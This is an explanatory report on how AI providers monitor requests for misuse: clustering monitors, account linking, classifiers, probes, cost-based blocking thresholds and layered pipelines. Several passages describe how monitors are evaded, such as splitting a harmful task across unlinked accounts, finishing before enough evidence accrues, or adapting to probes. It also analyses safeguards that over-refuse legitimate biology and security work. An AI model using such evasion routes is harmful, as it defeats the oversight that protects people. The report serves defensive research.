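6. If either is true, a second language model reads the request together with the most suspicious earlier entries, and decides whether to allow or refuse it.

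Suppose the monitor adds up the three highest scores in a cluster of related requests (k = 3) and calls the second model for a review when the total exceeds a limit of 1.4. A cluster already contains requests from three accounts, with scores of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.35. These add up to 1.30, so none of them triggered a review. A fourth account then sends a related request that scores 0.50. The three highest scores now add up to 1.45, so the monitor calls the second model. It would have let the same request through in an empty cluster.

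The second model receives the scores, a shortened version of the text, and a label for each entry's session. Its instructions are to treat the scores as hints rather than proof, and to give similar evidence from several sessions more weight than repetition within one. It can refuse only the current request, because the earlier answers have already been sent. Someone could therefore finish a harmful task that takes very few steps before the cluster contains enough evidence, unless one step is suspicious enough by itself.

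### Why cluster centres save time

Let N be the number of past requests and M the number of clusters. The table compares three ways to find the past requests related to a new one:

| Method | Comparisons per new request | With 1 million past requests and 2,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster all requests again | about N² | 1 trillion |
| Compare with every past request | N | 1 million |
| Compare with every cluster centre | M | 2,000 |

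The total cost of a request is then roughly:

cost = first score + d × M + M × log M + q × C

Here d is the length of an embedding, and M × log M is the computation needed to rank the clusters by similarity. C is the computation needed to call the second model, and q is 1 if the monitor calls it and 0 if not.

The saving depends on having far fewer clusters than requests. If the operator sets the similarity threshold so high that most requests open a new cluster, M becomes almost as large as N. Specialised search indexes can also find similar past requests without comparing every one, but clusters have the advantage of collecting related scores in one place, where the monitor can add them up.

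Brown and colleagues report negligible extra delay for about 99% of traffic. The rest has to wait for the second model. At the same rate, a provider with 10 million requests a day would send about 100,000 of them to the second model.

### Results on simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on 50 harmful tasks based on cybersecurity exercises, each spread over several accounts. They mixed these into harmless records of coding agents and web assistants, and repeated the test with five different samples of harmless traffic. They compared the monitor with a standard one that used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, but had no memory of other conversations.

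Recall here is the share of harmful tasks in which the monitor refused at least one harmful request. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which it refused any request.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | With memory | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Without memory | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | With memory | 65.8% | 1.47% |
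| 100 | Without memory | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With memory, lower limits | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Without memory, lower threshold | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The new monitor compares best at 85% recall, where it made fewer than half as many false refusals. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the difference in recall is about five of the 50 tasks. The five repetitions varied only the harmless traffic, so they give little evidence of how the monitor would do on other harmful tasks.

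The researchers also say the monitor catches these tasks about 30% earlier. Their measure of delay fell from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. However, this measure counts a missed task at its full length, so it falls when the monitor catches more tasks, even if the monitor catches none of them sooner.

### Would it work on real traffic?

Even the harder test assumed that about 1% of conversations were harmful, which is probably far above the rate in real traffic. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse in a year. For a provider with 10 million accounts, that would be about 1 in 12,000. Some misusers go undetected, but the total would have to be about 120 times the number banned to reach 1% of accounts.

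The base rate matters a great deal because the monitor refuses requests directly instead of passing them to a reviewer. Brown and colleagues give the example of 272 harmful conversations mixed with 27,200 harmless ones. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would refuse something in about 400 harmless conversations. If the 272 harmful ones represent all 50 tasks, it would catch about 33 tasks, so it would disrupt about 12 harmless conversations for each task it caught. With 100,000 harmless conversations per harmful one, it would disrupt about 12,000 for each task caught, even if recall stayed the same.

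Recall would probably fall, because harmless requests also fill the clusters. Suppose 1% of harmless requests score high enough to count as evidence, and the monitor needs five such entries to start a review. A cluster of 100 harmless requests has about a 0.3% chance of reaching five, while a cluster of 1,000 has about a 97% chance. The operator would have to raise the limits or delete old entries, and either change could hide a slow campaign. This may be one reason the monitor's advantage narrowed as the researchers added more harmless traffic.

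The harmless traffic was also probably easier to classify than a real provider's. It came from public collections, which may include little of the authorised security work that caused so many false alarms at Snowflake. If the 1.47% rate of wrongful refusals were spread evenly over all users, a developer who starts ten conversations a day would be wrongly refused about once a week. In practice, a few professions would probably get most of the refusals.

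The test still supports the basic idea, because both monitors used the same language model, so the improvement probably came from the memory. But the test doesn't show that a large provider could let the monitor refuse requests without further checks.

### Splitting one actor and merging strangers

A monitor that combines requests can make two kinds of linkage error. It can attribute one actor's requests to several unrelated people, or unrelated people's requests to one actor.

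In the earlier example with a million accounts, a misusing account sent 200 requests a month and got 10 flags on average, enough to reach the limit. If those requests came from five accounts that the monitor couldn't link, each would get only 2 flags on average, the same as an ordinary account. But if the monitor wrongly merged five ordinary accounts, for example because their owners share an office network, the group would get 10 flags on average and reach the limit in about 54% of months.

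In the monitor by Brown and colleagues, requiring more similarity to join a cluster splits more actors across clusters but merges fewer strangers. Six testers spent two months looking for weaknesses. They found that requests with a single goal sometimes ended up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous entries stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. In response, the researchers made the monitor consider several related clusters at once, remove duplicates, and show the second model only the most suspicious entries.

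In the tests, people who repeatedly tried to get a harmful answer tended to reuse similar wording, even under different user names. This had an unexpected benefit, because the monitor refused a growing share of their requests as related activity built up across sessions.

However, unrelated actors can send similar requests. When a serious flaw in popular software becomes public, thousands of security teams may ask about it on the same day. Their requests could form a cluster with many moderately suspicious scores from different sessions, which the second model's instructions treat as strong evidence. A team member could then get a refusal partly because of what strangers had asked, and couldn't see or challenge that evidence.

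Khilar measured how well content alone can link accounts. In a final test on 17 weeks of real chat traffic, three detectors caught a simulated copying campaign in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In earlier tests of one detector, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it found only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts.

When the campaign made up 2.5% or less of accounts, no detector both kept false alarms near the intended rate and caught campaigns reliably. In one experiment, the campaign's accounts stood out at every population size when examined as a group, but as the population grew, the detector no longer picked the right accounts to examine. Independent evidence about which accounts belong together could therefore help a great deal.

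### The limit when accounts can't be linked

Sun and colleagues prove that no monitor relying only on the record of requests can give strong protection while rarely blocking harmless users if the provider can't link an actor's accounts, harmless users make the same requests as that actor, and refused users can try again.

The proof relies on two different situations producing the same record. Suppose three accounts each ask one harmless question, and the answers are dangerous only in combination. Three strangers may have asked, in which case nothing is wrong, or one person may be reading all three answers and have the dangerous combination. Even a more capable monitor can't tell which is happening, because the answers are combined outside the service.

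Memory can still be useful despite this result. Sun and colleagues calculated what share of comparable harmless requests an ideal monitor would have to block to stop all 91 tasks in their test if every user tried only once. The share was 17.5% if each harmless user appeared under a new identity, but only about 0.8% if harmless requests came from stable, recognisable accounts, because the monitor could then concentrate on newcomers. This advantage largely disappeared once refused users could try again.

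Sun and colleagues also tested an adapted version of the monitor by Brown and colleagues. When limited to blocking at most 1% of harmless requests that closely matched harmful ones and 0.5% of unrelated requests, it blocked nothing. This is weak evidence against the original monitor, because the original had false-positive rates of 1.47% or more in the results above. The adapted version's judge also read at most 400 characters of a request, which cut off the question in almost all the matched harmless requests.

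### Evidence from outside the requests

A provider can get around the limit by using evidence from outside the requests. Anthropic attributed the copying campaigns of February 2026 using signs of shared infrastructure and reports from industry partners, as well as internet addresses and request metadata, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*.

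Collecting data such as internet addresses and payment details to link accounts requires no effort from honest users, but it reduces their privacy and can cause different people to be treated as one user. Students at one university may share an internet address, and a family may share a payment card. A match on several independent details is therefore much stronger evidence than a match on one.

Evidence about some of a campaign's accounts can help a monitor find the rest. In one of Khilar's tests, the monitor started with 30% of a campaign's accounts, used the content of their requests to find the others, and recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign's accounts. The test used thresholds set with knowledge of the correct answer and assumed the campaign's size was known, so a real provider would probably find fewer.

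Khilar also proposes a test in which the provider slows down a suspicious group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and checks whether the same work moves to other accounts. Because the weeks are random, ordinary trends in traffic are unlikely to match them. In simulations, the test found every campaign that moved its work in this way, but it also gave a false alarm in 82% to 98% of cases when a harmless team had backup accounts. The test took 12 weeks, during which any legitimate customers in the group would have had slower service.

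### Identity checks

Verifying customers' identities makes it easier to link one person's accounts. In a 2025 study, Brown and colleagues suggest that AI providers could build on the know-your-customer rules that require banks to verify account holders. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic has introduced stronger verification for account types it considers high-risk, including educational and research accounts.

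Most people who have to pass these checks are honest. A provider that wrongly rejected 1% of a million applicants a year would turn away 10,000 people. People without a passport or bank account would be especially likely to lose access. The provider would also hold people's identities alongside their questions about health, money or legal trouble, so a data leak could do more damage. Some people might stop asking such questions even if no leak happened.

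An identity check also shows who opened an account, who may not be the person writing the requests. In one campaign that Khilar cites from Anthropic's September report, thousands of accounts passed on customers' requests. Verifying the account holders would not have identified those customers, and a monitor that treated each account as one person would have mixed together requests from many unrelated customers.

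Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials as another option. In one design, an outside organisation checks a person's identity once and issues a digital credential. The AI provider can then recognise accounts that use the same credential without learning the person's name. This protects privacy better than sending a passport to every provider, but someone still has to run the checks. People who can't get a credential would remain excluded, and others could lend or sell theirs.

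### The cost of new accounts

A provider can also make accounts more expensive to open, for example by charging a fee or requiring a payment method it hasn't seen before. If each new account cost $5, an honest customer would usually pay once, while an operation with 24,000 accounts, the number Anthropic reported for the three copying campaigns together, would pay $120,000.

Charging a fee for each account works best against harms that need many accounts. Someone who needs only five would pay $25, which is unlikely to deter anyone planning serious harm. The fee could still discourage students and people in poorer countries, and companies that open a separate account for each project would pay it repeatedly.

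Sun and colleagues also list reputation and rate limits. An account could start with a low request limit and get a higher one after months of ordinary use. A new actor would then need more time or more accounts to do the same work. But an honest company with an urgent project would face the same low limit, and someone who lost access to an old account would have to start again.

### Scoped authorisation

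Scoped authorisation lets an account act only for a specific purpose. A security company might prove that it has permission to test certain computers, and its agent would then get access only to those computers. The monitor would not have to infer from the wording whether the work is legitimate. This could have resolved many of the false alarms in Snowflake's review.

Restricting dangerous tools to authorised accounts reduces the need to link requests across accounts, because combining several unauthorised accounts doesn't provide access to those tools. The protection is weaker for harms that need only ordinary abilities, such as writing text or explaining published research, because restricting those abilities would affect nearly everyone.

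The burden falls mainly on people with legitimate but unusual work, who have to apply, provide evidence and wait for approval. A large company can assign staff to this, but an independent researcher may have no employer to vouch for them. Work also changes as it proceeds, so an engineer who traces a fault to a system outside the approved list would have to stop and ask for permission again. A provider can limit this by requiring authorisation only for its most dangerous tools, which most customers never use.

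## Where a rule on a single request does better

When a single request can do the harm, a monitor that waits for a pattern detects it too late, because linking accounts, learning baselines and adding up scores all take time. In the earlier example with a million accounts, a misusing account took ten days on average to reach the limit of 10 flags. An operator can accept that delay for spam, because the first few messages do little harm. But one answer that explains how to make a nerve agent, or one command that deletes a hospital's only copy of its records, can do irreversible damage.

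### Conditions that need no baseline

Some rules check a plain fact about a single request. A platform can compute a hash (a short fingerprint of a file) for each uploaded image and look it up in a list of hashes of known illegal images. A match is equally serious whether the account is new or ten years old, and however other users behave. Similarly, if a company forbids its agents to call the payroll system, a single call breaks the rule, however much the agents' behaviour normally varies. Wrongdoing in old records can contaminate a baseline, but these rules don't use one.

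Such rules also largely avoid the false-alarm problem. Two different files almost never have the same hash under a modern algorithm, so most false alarms come from mistakes in the list. If 1 upload in 10 million is illegal, the list covers half of the illegal images, and the rule wrongly flags 1 harmless upload in a billion, about 98% of its alarms will be correct.

Engineers can test a simple rule on every possible input. If an operator decides which of 12 job roles may use which of 30 tools, there are 360 pairs of role and tool, and a program can check them all after each update. Nobody can do this for a classifier that reads free text, because the number of possible requests is practically unlimited.

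A complete test shows that the rule works as written, but the rule may still miss some kinds of harm. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that network detectors based on signatures of known attacks are very precise on those attacks but fail entirely on new variants.

### Why anomaly detectors struggled in practice

Anomaly detectors don't need a list of known attacks, yet network operators rarely used them. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why detectors based on machine learning had succeeded so much less in practice than in research. *Mind the Gap* (2020) summarises their answer as six challenges:

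- Machine learning is better at finding similarities than differences.
- Errors are very costly.
- A detector reports that something is unusual, while the operator needs to know whether it is harmful and what to do about it.
- Normal traffic varies enormously.
- Sound evaluation is difficult.
- Attackers adapt to the detector.

The "closed world" of the title is the assumption that the training examples cover everything the detector will meet. An online shop can tolerate that assumption because recommending the wrong book does little harm, whereas a false security alarm can take an analyst hours to investigate.

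Language-model judges help most with separating harmful behaviour from behaviour that is only unusual. A judge's instructions describe the harm, so it doesn't have to treat rarity as a warning sign, and it can give a likely explanation of what the user was trying to do. It can also recognise the same request in different words, so some natural variation doesn't affect its verdict. But it often can't tell whether anyone authorised the work, as Snowflake's false alarms showed.

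A better judge doesn't solve the other problems. Harm is still rare, so false alarms can outnumber true ones. Evaluation remains difficult, partly because language models now write much of the test data. Attackers can also adapt to a judge, as they did to earlier detectors.

These difficulties also affect classifiers that judge single requests, but a classifier that looks for one narrow kind of harm has an easier task than a detector that looks for anything unusual, and it can reach very low false-alarm rates.

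### Anthropic's weapons classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Staff write rules about what is allowed, a language model generates training examples from the rules, and a classifier learns from the examples. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and needed 23.7% more computation.

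*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage version that uses less compute. A probe checks each answer while the model writes it. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. Both stages use the current conversation but nothing from the user's other sessions.

The researchers ran this system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at about 1%.

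The 0.05% refusal rate includes correct refusals, so the false-positive rate can't be much higher than that. In the earlier example with 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, the same refusal rate would mean about 5,000 refusals a day, at most 2% of them correct.

Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. The older figure is based on about 19 conversations. It is also a percentage of conversations, while the newer one is a percentage of queries. In the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, a system with the older design refused 0.073% of queries, which makes the drop about a third.

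Testers found one serious gap in the new system in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. At the older rate, they would have found 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence that the new system is cheaper is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it protects better.

### Google's probes for cyber misuse

Cyber misuse is harder to classify, because harmful requests closely resemble ordinary security work. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini models instructed to judge the same prompts:

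| Monitor | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attack prompts missed | Attacks over several messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 11.4% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 20.9% |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model judge. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash only for prompts on which the probe was uncertain gave a lower overall error than using Flash for every prompt, although the margins of error were wide. It also cost about one-fiftieth as much. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini products.

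On 10 million ordinary prompts a day, even the lowest false-positive rate in the table would produce 20,000 false alarms. These monitors are accurate enough to choose prompts for a closer check, but not to block users without one. The false alarms would also mainly affect people who work in security. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged their harmless questions almost 50 times as often as ordinary coding prompts.

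All the monitors in the table missed more attacks when the harmful purpose emerged over several messages than when the whole attack was in one short prompt. Kramár and colleagues also say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

### When one request is enough to act on

*Intrusion Detection Using Cost-Sensitive Classification* (2008) recommends choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost, which may differ from the one most likely to be correct. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the cost of answering it if it is, and W the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the cheaper choice if:

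p × H > (1 − p) × W

Suppose a request has probability p of being harmful, H is the harm from allowing it if it is harmful, and W is the harm from blocking it if it is harmless. The operator should block the request when pH exceeds (1 − p)W, which happens when p is above W / (W + H). For rare harms, 1 − p is almost 1, so the operator can simply compare the expected harm, pH, with W.

Suppose a classifier flags a question about altering a virus. Only 1 in 10,000 such questions comes from someone planning an attack, and for 1 in 10,000 of those people the answer would turn a failed attempt into an attack that costs $100 billion. Answering a harmful question then costs $10 million on average. A wrong block costs a researcher $20 in lost time. Compare this with a request for an advertisement that is probably genuine but might be spam:

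| | Question about a virus | Possible spam |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 0.01% | 20% |
| Cost of answering if harmful | $10 million | $0.50 |
| Cost of a wrong block | $20 | $2 |
| Expected cost of answering | $1,000 | $0.10 |
| Expected cost of blocking | about $20 | $1.60 |
| Lowest probability that justifies blocking | 1 in 500,000 | 80% |

The provider should block the question about the virus, even though 9,999 of every 10,000 such blocks are wrong. It should answer the possible spammer, who is 2,000 times as likely to mean harm, and keep watching the account. Suppose the account's history later raises the probability of spam to 90%, and the account would send another 1,000 advertisements. The provider should then suspend it, because the expected harm from leaving it open is $450, while a 10% chance of wrongly costing a customer $500 is an expected cost of $50.

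The result for the virus depends on guesses that nobody can check against a record of past attacks. If the answer made the difference for 1 attacker in 10 million instead of 1 in 10,000, the expected harm would be $1 and the provider should answer. The $20 estimate for a wrong block also leaves out the value of the research, and an operator who counts catastrophic costs on only one side can justify blocking almost anything. If 1 wrong block in 10,000 delayed a treatment worth $10 million, a wrong block would cost about $1,020 on average and answering would be slightly cheaper.

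Kramár and colleagues made a similar judgement when they set their probes' thresholds, giving the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the miss rate. These weights apply to rates, and ordinary prompts vastly outnumber attacks, so a single missed attack still counts for much more than a single wrong flag. With 100,000 ordinary prompts for every attack, one missed attack counts as much as 10,000 wrong flags.

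### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with advanced abilities in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. The company calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

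At launch, the classifiers blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company expected many false positives but accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. The alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months.

In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on more detailed rules, and in its tests the number of biology blocks fell by about 85%. Anthropic was therefore probably willing to answer most of the questions the launch version blocked. The company says the new classifier still generally responds to harmful content, but its announcement gives no miss rate.

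Anthropic also made each wrong block less harmful. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model usually answers it instead, and the user sees a notice. Someone who wants to understand a blood test may lose almost nothing from the switch. In the virus example, lowering the cost of a wrong block from $20 to $2 would justify blocking at a probability of 1 in 5 million. The substitute is much less useful to a professional who needs the stronger model, and Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development.

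When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic said its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This per-session rate is hard to compare with the 0.05% of queries for the weapons classifiers. If each session had 50 requests and flags were independent, flagging 0.1% of requests would affect about 5% of sessions.

An average also hides large differences between users. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, on independent testers' attempts to evaluate the model, reports a fallback rate of 100% on one benchmark, ProgramBench. Anthropic later added a classifier to block a technique that outside researchers had reported. It succeeds in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

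### Reasons and appeals

An operator that blocks a single request can give a specific reason. An employee who learns that an agent was stopped for calling the payroll system can check whether the agent made the call and show that the job requires access. A customer flagged because their account resembles a suspicious cluster can dispute much less, because part of the evidence is in other people's conversations.

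Anthropic at first hid from users a safeguard that made Fable 5 less helpful with requests about developing advanced language models. After protests, the company made it visible. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces Anthropic's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false positives. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made the wrong trade-off, and that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The visible safeguard would therefore wrongly block more requests from some harmless users.

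The reason a user sees for a block can still be incomplete. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a block. Users can report wrong blocks, and Anthropic says the reports help it narrow the safeguards. Reporting may not help someone who needs the stronger model's answer the same day.

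For its Opus 5 models, Anthropic also considers signals of how trustworthy an account is. This should reduce wrong blocks for established customers, but two people who send the same request may get different results, and neither can tell exactly why from the request alone.

### Cases that neither approach handles well

In biology, the text of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. It also mentions captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom.

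Suppose a new customer asks one question of this kind and never returns. If attackers are as likely as researchers to ask it, the question doesn't change the odds of harm, and the account has no history to change them either. The provider must either block everyone who asks or answer them all, and it can use the expected-cost formula to decide which mistake is less harmful. Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists, which gives professionals more permissive safeguards, adds evidence from outside the request. The programme can't identify a verified scientist who has harmful plans but only asks questions that fit the job.

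Harm divided among accounts that the provider can't link is just as hard to detect.

Small harms can also escape both kinds of monitoring if they stay within ordinary work. Suppose an employee opens 200 customer records a week as part of the job and sells the contents of three. Every access is permitted, and the weekly total matches what colleagues open. The company will probably learn of the sales only from outside, for example when a customer complains or the records appear for sale.

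## Combining both kinds of signal in one monitoring pipeline

Rules for single requests and monitors for patterns of behaviour each miss harm that the other can detect, so large providers run both, usually in a pipeline where checks that need few resources cover all traffic and those that need more cover a small part of it.

### From log to response

Companies divide the work differently, but a full pipeline has roughly these stages:

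| Stage | What happens | When |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Software records requests, answers, tool calls and identifiers | During the request |
| Cheap scoring | Rules and small classifiers score all traffic | Before or during the answer |
| Grouping | Software collects the scores by session, account or cluster | Seconds to hours later |
| Closer reading | A language model reads what the earlier stages flagged | During the answer for a few requests, later for the rest |
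| Human review | People decide the cases that the model can't settle | Hours to days later |
| Response | The operator blocks an answer or restricts an account | After any of the stages above |
| Feedback | Engineers use the reviewers' verdicts to adjust thresholds | Over weeks |

Every later stage in the pipeline depends on the log. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a misalignment monitor that looks for agents acting outside their user's instructions. The monitor still checks requests that reach the model without a persistent conversation identifier, but it can't join them into a trajectory or pause the conversation.

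Identifiers also matter when one business account serves thousands of people through an app. OpenAI lets such businesses attach a safety identifier to each request, so that OpenAI can restrict one person instead of the whole app.

Keeping logs conflicts with the privacy agreements discussed earlier. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days, which many customers in regulated industries found hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces an alternative for autumn 2026, in which customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage while Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of them.

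### Before and after the answer

According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic's classifiers run during the conversation. If one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer. In a narrow set of cases, the system stops Claude from answering.

For higher-risk uses of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's classifiers monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If the activity suggests harmful content, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check has examined it. The system then either blocks the answer or continues, so a false alarm from the classifiers causes only a short delay.

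Analysis that is too slow to stop the answer it examines can still affect the next one. A monitor might spend ten minutes on an account's history and store the result as a single risk score. When the account sends another request, software can look up that score in milliseconds. This lets a pattern-level signal influence an immediate decision, except on an account's first request.

### Screening

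The simplest way to combine two checks is to let a cheap one read everything and a careful one read only what the cheap one flagged. If the checks err independently, their rates multiply:

combined recall = r₁ × r₂

combined false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

In the earlier example with 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, the first check, which takes little compute, flagged 95 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. Suppose the careful check then reviews these flagged requests, catching 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. About 86 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones remain flagged, which raises precision from 0.09% to about 8%.

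Running the careful check on all 10 million requests would find 90 harmful ones and raise 100,000 false alarms. Screening the requests first would miss about four of those 90, but would cut both the false alarms and the careful check's workload by 99%.

The calculation is too optimistic if both checks make the same mistakes. When both have a false-positive rate of f and their errors on harmless requests have a correlation of r, the careful check wrongly passes on this share of the harmless requests it receives:

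f + r × (1 − f)

With a correlation of 0.2, that figure is 20.8% instead of 1%, so the pipeline raises about 20,800 false alarms a day and precision falls to 0.4%. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* had an average correlation of about 0.2, although on a different task.

OpenAI tries to reduce this problem in biology by training the model's refusals separately from its classifiers. Separate training may not help much if the model and the classifiers both receive only the same ambiguous question. A check that also has the account's history, or proof that someone authorised the work, is less likely to repeat the mistakes of a low-compute check that lacked this information.

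Screening single requests also misses any harm that isn't visible in a single request, such as a click farm. The pipeline needs a second screen for patterns, such as a count of clicks per account, and the careful check should cover whatever either screen flags. If the pattern screen flags 1,000 accounts with 200 requests each, the careful check has to process another 200,000 requests, twice as many as it gets from the request screen. Summarising each account first makes this volume manageable.

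### Multiplying the odds

Screening discards information because it treats a request that barely passes the low-compute check the same as one that passes easily. A provider can instead multiply the odds of harm by the strength of each signal.

Suppose the base rate is 1 harmful request in 100,000. The cheap check flags 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, so its flag multiplies the odds by 95. A separate monitor flags suspicious accounts, which send 50% of harmful requests and 0.05% of harmless ones, so its flag multiplies the odds by 1,000. If a request has both flags, the odds are:

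1/99,999 × 95 × 1,000 ≈ 0.95

This is a probability of harm of about 49%. The request flag alone would give about 0.1% and the account flag alone about 1%, both much too low to act on.

The result again depends on independence. The account monitor may itself count flagged requests, or security researchers may trigger both monitors with the same legitimate work. Harmless requests that the cheap check flags will then come from flagged accounts more often than other harmless requests do. The table shows the effect, assuming the signals are still independent for harmful requests:

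| Correlation between the flags on harmless requests | Flagged harmless requests that come from flagged accounts | Value of the account flag | Probability of harm with both flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | 1,000 | 49% |
| 0.009 | 0.25% | 200 | 16% |
| 0.04 | 1% | 50 | 4.5% |
| 0.22 | 5% | 10 | 0.9% |

A correlation below 0.01, which most analysts would consider negligible, reduces the probability from 49% to 16%. In the last row, the request flag adds no information because the lightweight check flags every request from the harmless accounts under suspicion.

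The provider can test for this without reviewing any requests, by counting how many get both flags. Out of 10 million requests a day, about 98 should get both if the signals are independent. If about 1,050 do instead, and the estimated base rate is roughly right, the account flag is worth only about 50.

A more general solution is to train a model on labelled cases, with both scores as inputs, so that it learns how much each score adds to the other. This requires many confirmed harmful cases with both scores, which few providers will have for rare harms.

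### Thresholds that depend on the account

A provider can also use an account's history to set how strictly the next request is judged. Suppose an expected-cost calculation says that a request should be blocked if its probability of harm exceeds 1%. How strong a signal that takes depends on the account:

| Account | Probability of harm before the request is scored | Signal needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
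| Long, unremarkable history | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 10,000 |
| New | 1 in 100,000 | about 1,000 |
| Suspicious history | 1 in 1,000 | about 10 |

A request flag worth 95 would block only the account with the suspicious history, even if all three accounts sent the same words. This is mathematically the same as multiplying the odds, so correlation causes the same errors. It is faster in practice because the provider can compute the threshold before the request arrives.

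OpenAI applies a version of this to Astra. The model normally answers dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, but it refuses most of them from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk in cybersecurity. OpenAI also gives its monitors more context for these accounts.

Legitimate specialists are the most likely to suffer from such a system, and the effect can reinforce itself. Suppose a security researcher sends 50 requests a day, and the classifier flags 1% of them at the normal threshold and 10% at the strict one. At first the researcher gets one flag every two days on average, but after the account moves to the strict threshold, that rises to five a day. If each flag counts as new evidence, the account will never return to the normal threshold.

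To prevent this, the provider can calculate every account's history with the normal threshold while applying a stricter one to new requests. It should also delete flags that reviewers have dismissed and let old ones expire. These measures don't help a researcher whose requests look like an attacker's even at the normal threshold.

For those users, OpenAI offers verified access through a programme called Daybreak. In OpenAI's published tests, Astra with standard safeguards completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that shows a security flaw can be used in an attack. With Daybreak Blue, the access level for verified defenders, it completed 92%. A qualified researcher who can't get verified therefore loses almost all of this help. Verified accounts are still monitored, since someone may steal one or use it outside its approved purpose.

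### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google's service for monitoring business customers' agents was in private preview in September 2026. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers:

1. Statistical methods and small machine-learning models look for outliers in all of an agent's logs.
2. A language model reads the flagged sessions, gives a verdict and explains it.
3. If a case needs closer examination, the service analyses individual tool calls, including their inputs.

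Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives the example of an agent that answers questions about a company's inventory. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the same tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit rule. The statistical layer flags the session because the agent repeats the call so many times, and the language model identifies the pattern as systematic scraping (the bulk copying of data). The service reports critical severity and a probability of 95%, and suggests limiting or blocking the user's access to the tool.

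The example shows that the model-based layer is useful, because a high call count alone doesn't explain what happened. But an employee doing an annual stock check could produce the same log, so the verdict would still depend on who the user was and what they were allowed to do. The 95% is the system's own estimate. To test it, Google or a customer would have to collect many findings with that rating and check whether about 95% were correct.

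Analysis happens outside the agent's live work, so it doesn't slow the request it examines. A customer's software can retrieve the findings and block later tool calls if the severity and probability are high enough. How much this prevents depends on the delay. Suppose copying the catalogue's 50,000 items takes about 17 minutes. If the software blocks the tool after five minutes, the user has already copied about 15,000 items. If a person reads the finding an hour later, the user has already copied the whole catalogue.

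The service works only for agents built with certain Google tools that record full prompts and responses in a US region. Other agents don't appear in its list, so a company that relies on the list could overlook them. Google says it is working on letting customers combine fixed rules with detectors described in plain language, and test them on past traffic before using them.

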